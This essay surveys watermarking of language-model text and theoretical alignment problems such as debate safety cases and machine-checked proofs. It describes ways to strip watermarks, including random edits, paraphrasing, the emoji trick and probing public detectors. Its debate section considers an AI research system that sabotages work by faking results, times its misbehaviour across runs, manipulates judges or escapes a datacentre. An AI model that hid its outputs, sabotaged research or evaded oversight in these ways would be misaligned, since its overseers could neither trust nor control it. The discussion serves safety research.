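Critics of Anthropic's decision to watermark Claude's text doubted that watermarking could preserve the text's quality. Daring Fireball's *Follow-Up Thoughts on Watermarking Schemes for AI-Generated Text* (2026) argued that randomness is there to improve the prose, so using it for another purpose must make the prose at least slightly worse. This would be true of schemes that raise the probabilities of certain words, but in the Gumbel scheme the key is as likely to favour a better word as a worse one.

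The scheme has a drawback that appears only when someone compares several answers. Suppose a user asks the model to toss a coin in 20 separate conversations. If the preceding tokens are the same each time, so are the pseudorandom numbers, and the model gives the same answer every time. A fair coin would land the same way 20 times in a row only about once in 500,000 attempts. Each answer on its own has the right distribution, a property that researchers call *distortion-free*, but the answers don't vary, so the user can detect the watermark without the key.

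### Undetectable watermarks

*Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2024) removed this flaw with a scheme that never uses the same pseudorandom numbers for two answers. The model begins each answer with truly random choices while the server tracks the *empirical entropy*, which measures how much randomness went into this particular text. A choice that had probability 1/2 adds one bit, and one that had probability 1/4 adds two. When the total is high enough, say 128 bits, the words so far become a seed. A pseudorandom function turns the key and the seed into the numbers that select the words that follow.

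Any particular opening with 128 bits of empirical entropy had a probability of 1 in 2^128, so two answers practically never share a seed. The detector has no record of where the seed is, so it tries each stretch of text as the seed and checks whether the words that follow fit it.

A watermark is *undetectable* if no efficient user without the key can tell the marked model from the original, even after many queries, each chosen in light of earlier answers. Christ and colleagues prove that their scheme is undetectable, assuming only that one-way functions exist. The detector works on any unbroken passage with enough empirical entropy, so a student who handed in only such a passage from a longer answer would still be caught.

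The scheme is fragile. If someone changes one word in a seed, the detector can no longer recompute the numbers that came from it. An editor who changes a word in every seed removes the whole watermark.

### Pseudorandom codes

*Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) introduced *pseudorandom codes* to make an undetectable watermark survive such changes. An ordinary error-correcting code adds structure to a message so that the receiver can repair damage. A pseudorandom code also adds structure, but its codewords look random to anyone without the key. The server draws a fresh codeword for every answer and uses its bits in place of random ones. The detector treats the text as a damaged codeword and uses the key to look for the structure.

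Suppose for simplicity that every token is a single bit. If the model assigns a probability of 70% to a 1, the server always writes 1 when the codeword's next bit is 1, and writes 1 with probability 40% when it is 0. Half of the codeword's bits are 1s, so the server still writes a 1 in 70% of cases. The text now agrees with the codeword 80% of the time. If the model had assigned a probability of 99% to a 1, they would agree only 51% of the time. The detector therefore cannot distinguish low entropy from damage to the text.

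The hidden structure consists of *parity checks*. Each check names a few positions where the codeword has an even number of 1s. A random string passes a given check half of the time. Suppose the key lists 10,000 checks of three positions each:

- Unmarked text passes about 5,000 checks, give or take 50.
- Marked text that agrees with the codeword in 80% of positions passes about 6,080.
- The same text passes about 5,550 after someone flips a random 10% of its bits, which is still 11 standard deviations above the average for unmarked text.

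Outsiders could find three-position checks by trying every combination, so the real construction uses longer checks and adds its own noise. It relies on *learning parity with noise* (LPN), a problem in which an attacker must recover secret bits after being told whether various sums of them are odd or even, with some of the answers wrong. Christ and Gunn need one of two assumptions, each stronger than the existence of one-way functions. One is that LPN is hard even for algorithms that run in time 2^O(√n), far longer than polynomial time. The other is that polynomial-time algorithms can solve neither LPN nor the *planted XOR* problem, in which someone has hidden a small set of strings that cancel out in a large collection of random ones.

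The resulting watermark is undetectable and survives cropping. If the text is long enough and has enough entropy, the watermark also survives random replacement of any fixed fraction of tokens below one half, or random deletion of any fixed fraction below one. Noah Golowich and Ankur Moitra later extended the tolerance to a constant fraction of arbitrary edits, again for high-entropy text. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026) examines how far theorists can relax the entropy requirement.

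Christ and Gunn concede that a watermark may not strictly need to be undetectable, because users might accept a noticeable change that does no harm. They chose undetectability because nobody can measure quality for every possible use of a text. If no efficient test can distinguish marked text from unmarked text, no efficient measure of quality can show a loss.

*Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) shows that any watermark that is both undetectable and robust contains a pseudorandom code. If someone asks the marked model for random bits, the output looks random because the mark is undetectable, and the detector recognises a damaged copy because the mark is robust. Building such a watermark from weaker assumptions would therefore require building a pseudorandom code from them. In August 2026, *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* still named the subexponential hardness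 of LPN as the basis for known codes.

### Why strong watermarks may be impossible

Random edits are a mild form of attack. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark *strong* if no attacker with limited computing power can erase it without significantly lowering the text's quality. Their theorem says that no scheme is strong if the attacker has two abilities:

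1. **Judging quality:** The attacker can tell whether a text is a good answer to the prompt.
2. **Making small changes:** The attacker can alter a text at random so that it often stays good, and a manageable number of such changes leads from any good answer to an almost random one.

The attacker changes the text a little, keeps the change if the result is still good, and repeats. After enough steps, the text barely depends on the original, which carried the mark, so the detector is hardly more likely to flag it than unmarked text. The attacker doesn't need to know the key or even which scheme the company uses.

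Suppose an essay has 100 sentences, each with 16 equally good wordings. At each step, the attacker picks a sentence at random and gives it one of its 16 wordings at random. After 1,000 steps, the chance that some sentence has never been picked is below 0.5%, so a detector that flags one unmarked text in a million will flag the resulting essay less than 0.5% of the time. Zhang and colleagues used the attack to remove three existing watermarks from language-model text, with little loss of quality.

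Readers of Aaronson's blog have questioned the second ability. One doubted that small changes can reach most good answers, since two equally good essays may have such different plans that every draft between them is worse. The attacker would then be limited to essays with the original plan, and a watermark in the choice of plan would survive. Another pointed out that the theorem allows the attacker as many steps as the walk needs, which could be astronomically many, so the attack may not be efficient.

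Edelman, Zhang and Barak (2023), in *Watermarking in the Sand*, expect their assumptions to become more realistic as AI systems improve. That seems right, because a better model is better at judging essays and can also rewrite a whole plan in one step. But the theorem is weakest when the attacker has only a poor model. Someone who needs a frontier model's help to write a text may have no other tool that can rewrite it equally well.

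Boaz Barak, who helped prove the theorem, said in a talk, *The Impossibility of (Strong) Watermarking*, that *weak* watermarks, which only have to withstand certain attackers and certain changes, can still be useful. Pseudorandom codes give guarantees of this kind, so they do not conflict with the theorem.

### Marking ideas instead of words

An attacker can defeat the schemes now in use with simpler methods than a long random walk. A student can have an open model paraphrase an essay, or ask for the essay in French and have another program translate it. The student can also ask for an emoji after every word and then delete the emojis. The server picked each word using a sequence that included the emojis, so the detector computes the wrong numbers for the words that remain.

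Aaronson thinks the interesting research question is how to mark a text's underlying ideas so that the mark survives translation. Nobody has settled on a formal definition of this. It would need to specify which texts express the same ideas, and the mark would have to lie in choices that all those texts share. In 2023, Aaronson also wondered whether anyone would want a model that could only write in one particular style.

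By August 2026, he thought recent work on marking concept vectors, a model's internal representations of meaning, "actually seems to work", though without theoretical guarantees. One reader replied that the method he linked to is only partly semantic, because it uses the meaning of the preceding text to choose a single token, which an attacker can still replace with a synonym. The reader also suggested that a fully semantic mark with a provable limit on false alarms may be possible, but would either take more computation or slightly distort the output. Zhang and colleagues' theorem applies to marks of every kind, so a theorist working on this has to specify which of the attacker's two abilities the scheme rules out.

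### Public detectors and forged marks

If a watermark's key is secret, everyone has to trust the company that holds it. If the police ask whether the company's model wrote a certain letter, the company could say no even if it did. Publishing the key would let anyone check, but then anyone could edit a text until the detector stopped flagging it, or put the company's mark on a text that its model never wrote.

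In 2023, Aaronson wanted a watermark that anyone could detect with a public key but only the holder of a private key could insert, and he did not know how to build one. That October, *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2023) proposed a solution that hides a digital signature in the text. The model writes a passage, the company signs it, and the model encodes the signature in the words that follow. Anyone can then check the signature.

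Protection against forgery conflicts with robustness. Suppose a model writes a long article that says a medicine is safe, and somebody inserts "not". A robust detector should still recognise the article as the model's work, which makes the company appear to have given dangerous advice. A signature on the exact wording would expose the change, but it would also fail after a harmless correction. *Let Watermarks Speak* (2024) proposes a watermark meant to be both robust and unforgeable. For quotations, Aaronson suggested a simpler solution in which the company offers a link to an authenticated copy of the conversation.

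A watermark detector that anyone can query gives attackers information, even if its key is secret. They can change a text slightly, query the detector again and learn which changes weaken the watermark. The original definition of a pseudorandom code doesn't cover this kind of attack. *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* strengthens the definition to cover attackers who can query the decoder repeatedly. For image generators, *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026) considers attackers who send queries in batches.

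All these schemes assume that the company runs the model. Someone who downloads an open model can pick tokens in the ordinary way, without the mark. Aaronson asked whether a developer could put the mark into the weights, so that removing it would mean more or less retraining the model. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn, Malkin and colleagues, 2024) puts a mark into the weights by altering them in a way that shows up in the text. Its proof that attackers cannot remove the mark depends on assumptions about what the attackers know.

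### From a prototype to a legal duty

OpenAI never released Aaronson's scheme. He says its leaders worried mostly that customers might dislike watermarks and move to a competitor that didn't use them. Each company therefore had a reason to wait for the others. He hoped that California would solve this by requiring every company to use watermarks, but the state's law covers only audiovisual content.

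Google DeepMind deployed a similar scheme, SynthID, for its Gemini models. SynthID draws several candidate tokens from the model's probabilities and runs a knockout tournament between them, in which the key determines the winner of each match. *Watermark for LLM-Generated Text* (Schneier, 2024) reports that the detector works on texts as short as 200 tokens.

Google tested SynthID on real users by watermarking some of Gemini's answers and comparing their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with those of unmarked answers. It found no statistically significant difference across about 20 million responses, and human raters who compared answers side by side saw no difference in quality. This is strong evidence that the watermark does not noticeably worsen individual answers, but people who rate one answer at a time would not notice a loss of variety between answers to the same question.

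The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls Google's detector public, but Aaronson says that people have to apply for access and that Google has rarely granted it. The detector was little help to his university colleagues, who wanted to check their students' work.

European law has since changed the companies' incentives. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. Systems already on the market have until 2 December to comply, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). The European Commission has published a voluntary code to help companies meet this duty (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Another law firm, Cuatrecasas, reports in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) that signatories have to combine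 several kinds of marking, including digitally signed metadata. Metadata alone would be of little use for text, because it disappears when somebody copies the words into another document.

Anthropic signed the code in July 2026 and chose a version of SynthID. When it published *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the mark was in two models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and the company was working on adding it to older ones. Anthropic applies the mark worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit it to Europe. OpenAI has also set out how it will comply, but its watermarking has so far focused on images and audio, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026).

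Anthropic's text detector is in private preview. Regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and educational organisations can apply for access, which the company plans to widen. The software engineer Sean Goedecke reads the EU code as eventually requiring companies to offer free detection to every EU citizen. If he is right, attackers will also be able to query the detector, and the stronger definition in *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* will fit companies' situation.

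Anthropic warns that a detected mark is not conclusive evidence of who wrote a text. If a person wrote the text and used Claude only to translate it, the mark will be strong because Claude chose every word. If Claude only proofread the text lightly, there will be little or no mark. The absence of a mark proves even less, since the text may be too short, heavily edited or the work of another model. If a university treated a missing mark as proof of innocence, students could escape detection by removing the mark.

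### Is this an alignment problem?

Some alignment researchers have told Aaronson that they want to stop a superintelligence from wiping out humanity, not stop students from cheating on term papers. *Watermarking considered overrated?*, a post on an alignment forum, adds that watermarks could get in the way of safety research. If a company publishes its model's token probabilities, users can pick the tokens themselves and avoid the watermark. The company therefore has to keep the probabilities secret, so fewer outsiders can do research that needs them.

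Aaronson replies that a watermark would make many kinds of misuse harder at once, because most of the harmful uses he listed for a language model, such as mass propaganda and impersonation, depend on hiding the model's involvement. He also raises the more general question of whether anyone can "stamp" an AI so that people can always recognise its outputs. He accepts that this may be impossible for an arbitrarily intelligent system, and says he would love a theorem that explains why.

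His second reply is the better case for theorists, but the existing schemes give it little support. They protect against people who try to hide their use of a company's model. An AI system trying to hide its own involvement could paraphrase its text with an unmarked model, and it would probably have both of the abilities assumed in the impossibility theorem. Christ and Gunn's work may matter more to alignment for its other application, steganography. They show that a hidden message can survive the random replacement of a constant fraction of the text, which bears on UK AISI's question about how well paraphrasing removes such messages.

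### Where the watermarking problems stand

The problems below come from Aaronson and the papers on watermarking, not from UK AISI's list.

| Problem | Status | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Can a company mark text so that no efficient user notices? | Solved | The proof assumes that one-way functions exist. Aaronson agrees that the scheme achieves what his did not. |
| Can an undetectable mark survive editing? | Advanced | Known schemes need plenty of entropy and assumptions stronger than one-way functions. |
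| Can anyone detect a mark that only the company can insert? | Advanced | Signatures achieve this, but conflict with tolerance for edits. |
| Can a mark in published weights resist removal? | Advanced | The proof limits what the attacker knows. |
| Can a mark resist every efficient attacker who preserves quality? | Advanced | The answer is no under the two assumptions, but nobody has shown how widely the second one holds. |
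| Can a mark survive translation and paraphrase? | Open | Practical methods exist, but the problem has no agreed formal statement. |

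## Judging a claimed solution and choosing a problem

A correct proof can fail to solve the posed problem, because it may prove a slightly different statement. AI systems now produce many proofs, so theorists will have to check more often whether a theorem matches the problem.

### Checking a claim

The first thing to check in a claimed solution is the quantifiers, the words "for every" and "there is". The no-coincidence conjecture requires one verifier that works for every circuit with property P. If each circuit could have its own verifier, the conjecture would be trivially true, because each verifier could accept its own circuit and reject all the others. Similar names can also mislead. The Komlós conjecture is roughly that some choice of plus and minus signs always balances a set of short vectors. Mathematicians have now proved it, but *Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly* (Hollom, 2026)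 also explains a counterexample to the "strong" Komlós conjecture.

The next step is to list what the proof assumes. For example, the defence for decision trees assumes uniformly random inputs, so it does not settle the question about efficiently defendable classes. If somebody refutes a hardness assumption that a proof relies on, the problem is open again, although the proof's conclusion may still be true.

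Whether a proof relativizes matters for debate and prover-verifier protocols, where an oracle represents human judgement, but not for the no-coincidence conjecture, where the verifier can read the whole circuit. A quick test for a protocol with one untrusted prover is to consider whether an expert gives an even or odd number of yes verdicts. If the protocol is supposed to check this with few questions for every possible expert, the claimed solution contains a mistake.

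Some theorems come close to relativizing. Guan and colleagues note that IP = PSPACE and MIP = NEXP *algebrize*, meaning that they hold for any oracle if the proof system can also query a polynomial that extends the oracle. Like the protocol for low-degree polynomials, this doesn't help when the oracle is a person.

Definitions also change. A pre-July 2026 theorem about stable arguments may use the definition that caused the error in prover-estimator debate. A result about random ReLU networks may concern a case in which the no-coincidence question makes no sense. Soundness normally covers every cheating prover, but in a rewindable proof it covers only provers that the verifier can fully rewind.

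Finally, it helps to ask the posers what they would accept and whether anyone has already answered the question. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found existing papers, and "open" meant only that the maintainer of the problem list knew of no solution. Posers may also accept different answers to the same problem. UK AISI asks for a proof of the no-coincidence conjecture, while ARC doubts that a proof exists and would value a verifier that merely seems to work.

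### What a solved problem is worth

A solution's practical value depends on what else a developer would have to show. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. The system works in an offline datacentre for about 12 hours at a time, doing what would take humans one to two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. They use debate in training to make the system honest, which here means giving correct answers.

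The developers have to defend four claims:

| Claim | What a proof could show | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game well | Debaters of realistic size can reach an approximate equilibrium | Training has levelled off, and the debaters are not avoiding good strategies |
| 2. Playing well means being right on nearly all questions | Debate gives nearly the same answers as an exhaustive process | The exhaustive process would find the truth, and small errors would not change its answers |
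| 3. The error rate stays low in use | – | The developers keep training the system, and do so often enough |
| 4. The remaining errors cannot cause an unacceptable outcome | The chance of enough errors in one run | How many bad actions sabotage would take, and whether runs can coordinate |

A bound on the debaters' size supports part of the first claim, and a soundness theorem supports only part of the second. The corrected theorem on prover-estimator debate partly supports both, but it is useful only for stable arguments.

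In the exhaustive process, debaters would make every possible argument and counterargument, and people would judge every branch. A theorem can show that debate reaches the same answers as this process with less work, but not that those answers are true. The people judging may share a bias, and a researcher's good taste may come from experience that nobody can turn into a step-by-step argument. A debater could also use a word in different senses in different subclaims, and a judge who sees only the last subclaim would miss the change. Prover-estimator debate does not include the cross-examination that would expose this trick.

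Experiments have not filled these gaps. Buhl and colleagues report that debate has improved judges' accuracy when the debaters had information the judges lacked, but not when the debaters had little or no extra information. They offer no evidence for stability and do not know how to guarantee that debaters explore all their good strategies.

The fourth claim shows that the distribution of errors across runs can matter a lot. Suppose the system takes 1,000 actions in a run, one action in 1,000 is bad, and sabotage takes ten bad actions. If the errors are independent, only about one run in nine million has at least ten. But a system that behaved perfectly in 99 runs and took 100 bad actions in the next would have the same average error rate. It could do this without communicating between runs, by misbehaving only on a certain kind of task. The developers therefore also rely on continued training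 and on a final check that requires a paper to survive several separate debates.

By this measure, a way to guarantee exploration would be worth more than a sharper bound on the estimator's size. Buhl and colleagues call the lack of such a guarantee a major gap. A method for eliciting bad contexts might also help with the later claims. They concede the argument is weak with current techniques. The argument also fails if a single bad action could be disastrous, though they hope early systems could do useful alignment research in settings where no single action is that dangerous.

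### Objections to theory

Aaronson has no systematic answer to what theory can do for alignment, and doubts that theorists are working on the largest part of the problem. He suggests that finding a mathematical statement of "this AI will be nice and will do what I want" may be 90% of the problem. UK AISI's approach avoids a full formal statement by treating human judges as an oracle, but the difficulty reappears in the second claim, which depends on people judging well.

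One commenter on UK AISI's agenda expected debate to fail but was glad it led to subproblems that would be useful anyway. Researchers who start from other methods, such as training on human feedback, run into the same subproblems. UK AISI says most of its problems are modular. That is a good reply to doubts about debate for the problems of exploration hacking and systematic human error, but a bound on the estimator's size is of little use without the protocol.

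A reader of Aaronson's talk compared alignment researchers to chimpanzees trying to align humans, and thought that a superhuman AI would easily beat any method they devised. A proof answers part of this objection, since intelligence does not help a lying prover in the coin-tossing game with two networks. A superhuman system would do better to attack the proof's assumptions, for example by manipulating the judge or saving notes outside a machine that the verifier rewinds.

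*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment researchers for mostly using safety cases to justify finished systems, whereas engineers in established safety-critical industries use them throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. This criticism only partly applies to the debate sketch, which is meant to identify what research is still needed before anyone builds the system. However, the sketch covers only research sabotage in detail and leaves malicious code and escape from the datacentre for later.

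### What machine-written proofs change

OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts on 6 October 2026, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a refutation of the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH), and Anthropic released its own proof hours later. Hundreds of papers assume ETH, which concerns 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a list of conditions that each involve at most three yes-or-no variables. Under ETH, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes time at least 2^(cn) for n variables, where c is some fixed positive number.

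OpenAI's algorithm takes time 2^(O(n·log log n/√(log n))), up to a polynomial factor. Ignoring constants, the exponent is still about 97% of n with a million variables, so the algorithm matters only for theory.

Guan and colleagues described the refutations as still under review. Ryan Williams and two of ETH's originators, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, are leading an independent review of OpenAI's proof. Enter.co reports that they asked for all the raw data and warned that their participation does not certify the result. Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that he had not verified the proof but thought it safe to assume that ETH is false. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had already posted simpler proofs. In December, Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* still described the refutations as claims.

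OpenAI also released a version of its proof in Lean. The computer scientist Stefan Szeider expects the refutation to hold up, but pointed out that people must check whether the Lean statement matches the paper's (Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026)). Computational Complexity notes that the bound in Lean is a little weaker than the paper's.

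Checking that the formal statement matches the intended problem is essential, even when a program has accepted the proof. *OEIS Open* (2026) tested language models on conjectures about integer sequences, including one about the largest number of regions that overlapping five-pointed stars can form. The proof-checking program accepted a proof that relied on how the formal statement defined the maximum and gave no geometric argument that more regions are impossible.

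Two more announcements followed in November:

- **The Riemann hypothesis:** Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, released a proof in 17 million lines of Lean. Independent mathematicians confirmed its steps with several proof-checking programs, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.
- **VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP:** OpenAI and Anthropic each released a proof. Anthropic's passed three independent checkers, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), but the company acknowledged that no human mathematician had yet checked it (RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*).

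Proof-checkers are particularly convincing for famous conjectures because many experts know exactly how those conjectures should be stated. The formal statement of an alignment problem would have to include a recent definition, such as that of a stable argument. A proof-checker would probably have caught the error in the first version of prover-estimator debate, but it could not have determined which definition fits real arguments.

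We don't know whether a machine-written proof has settled any of the listed alignment problems. None of the results described here does so directly, but one of the 722 manuscripts could contain an answer that nobody has connected with the list, so it is worth searching them before starting work on a problem. Guan and colleagues used AI to write much of their code, draft parts of the paper and look for mistakes, but say they developed the theory themselves.

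Now that ETH has been refuted, anyone hoping to prove that the estimator in debate needs exponential time can no longer safely assume it. Watermarks are less affected, because Christ and Gunn's scheme can rely on an assumption that rules out only algorithms running in time 2^O(√n). If n is a million, √n is only 1,000, far below the exponent of the algorithm that refuted ETH. That algorithm also doesn't apply efficiently to every problem in NP, because translating a problem into 3-SAT may add many variables.

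An outright refutation of the no-coincidence conjecture, which would prove that NP ≠ coNP, may also be closer than it was. According to Root.cz, Aaronson now feels for the first time that a proof of the weaker statement P ≠ NP may not be far off.

Researchers who pose problems could also ask for more than a proof. An advisory panel that OpenAI created recommended that AI companies publish results openly, provide Lean proofs, explain how they selected the tasks, and fund experts to analyse the results (UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*). Knowing how tasks were selected helps readers judge a single reported success, because the model may have tried ten problems or ten thousand.

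### Choosing a problem

Five criteria matter most in choosing a problem: it is stated exactly, the person who posed it still answers questions, there are partial results to build on, there is a source of funding, and even a negative answer would be valuable. The table applies four of these criteria to some of the problems.

| Problem | Is the statement exact? | Who can judge an answer? | Partial results | Value of a negative answer |
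|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-coincidence conjecture for reversible circuits | Yes | ARC | An amplification that needs an unproved assumption | High, since ARC might change direction |
| Matching sampling on deep random networks | Only for a positive answer | ARC | A method for wide, shallow networks | High, since it would undermine ARC's plan early |
| A natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently PAC learnable | Only for a positive answer | ARC | A separation without the word "natural" | Moderate, since it would limit what defenders can hope for |
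| Size of the estimator in debate | After a restatement | The protocol's designers | A corrected upper bound | Low, since a newer protocol has no estimator |
| Independence of evidence | No | UK AISI or Resolution | A definition that demands too much evidence | Unclear until somebody states the problem |

Two of these problems are stated precisely enough to prove a positive answer but not a negative one, because "mechanistic" and "natural" have no formal definitions. A theorist who suspects a negative answer should start by defining the term or choose another problem.

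Now that the large funding calls have closed, a researcher's funding depends more on their employer than on the problem they choose. ARC's problems best suit someone who works at ARC, while a university theorist may prefer a problem that doesn't require access to an organisation's unpublished work.

An exact statement now also has a disadvantage, because an AI system can work on it. OpenAI says that its model produced the refutation of ETH on 16 October and that the Lean check was complete a day later. The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions* reports that Impagliazzo worries such models could leave people mainly verifying what machines discover. In alignment, people still have to find the right definitions, and Buhl and colleagues expect that understanding alignment better will help people evaluate solutions that AI systems propose. A theorist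 could define independent evidence, test the definition on real arguments, and then let an AI system try to prove the theorem.
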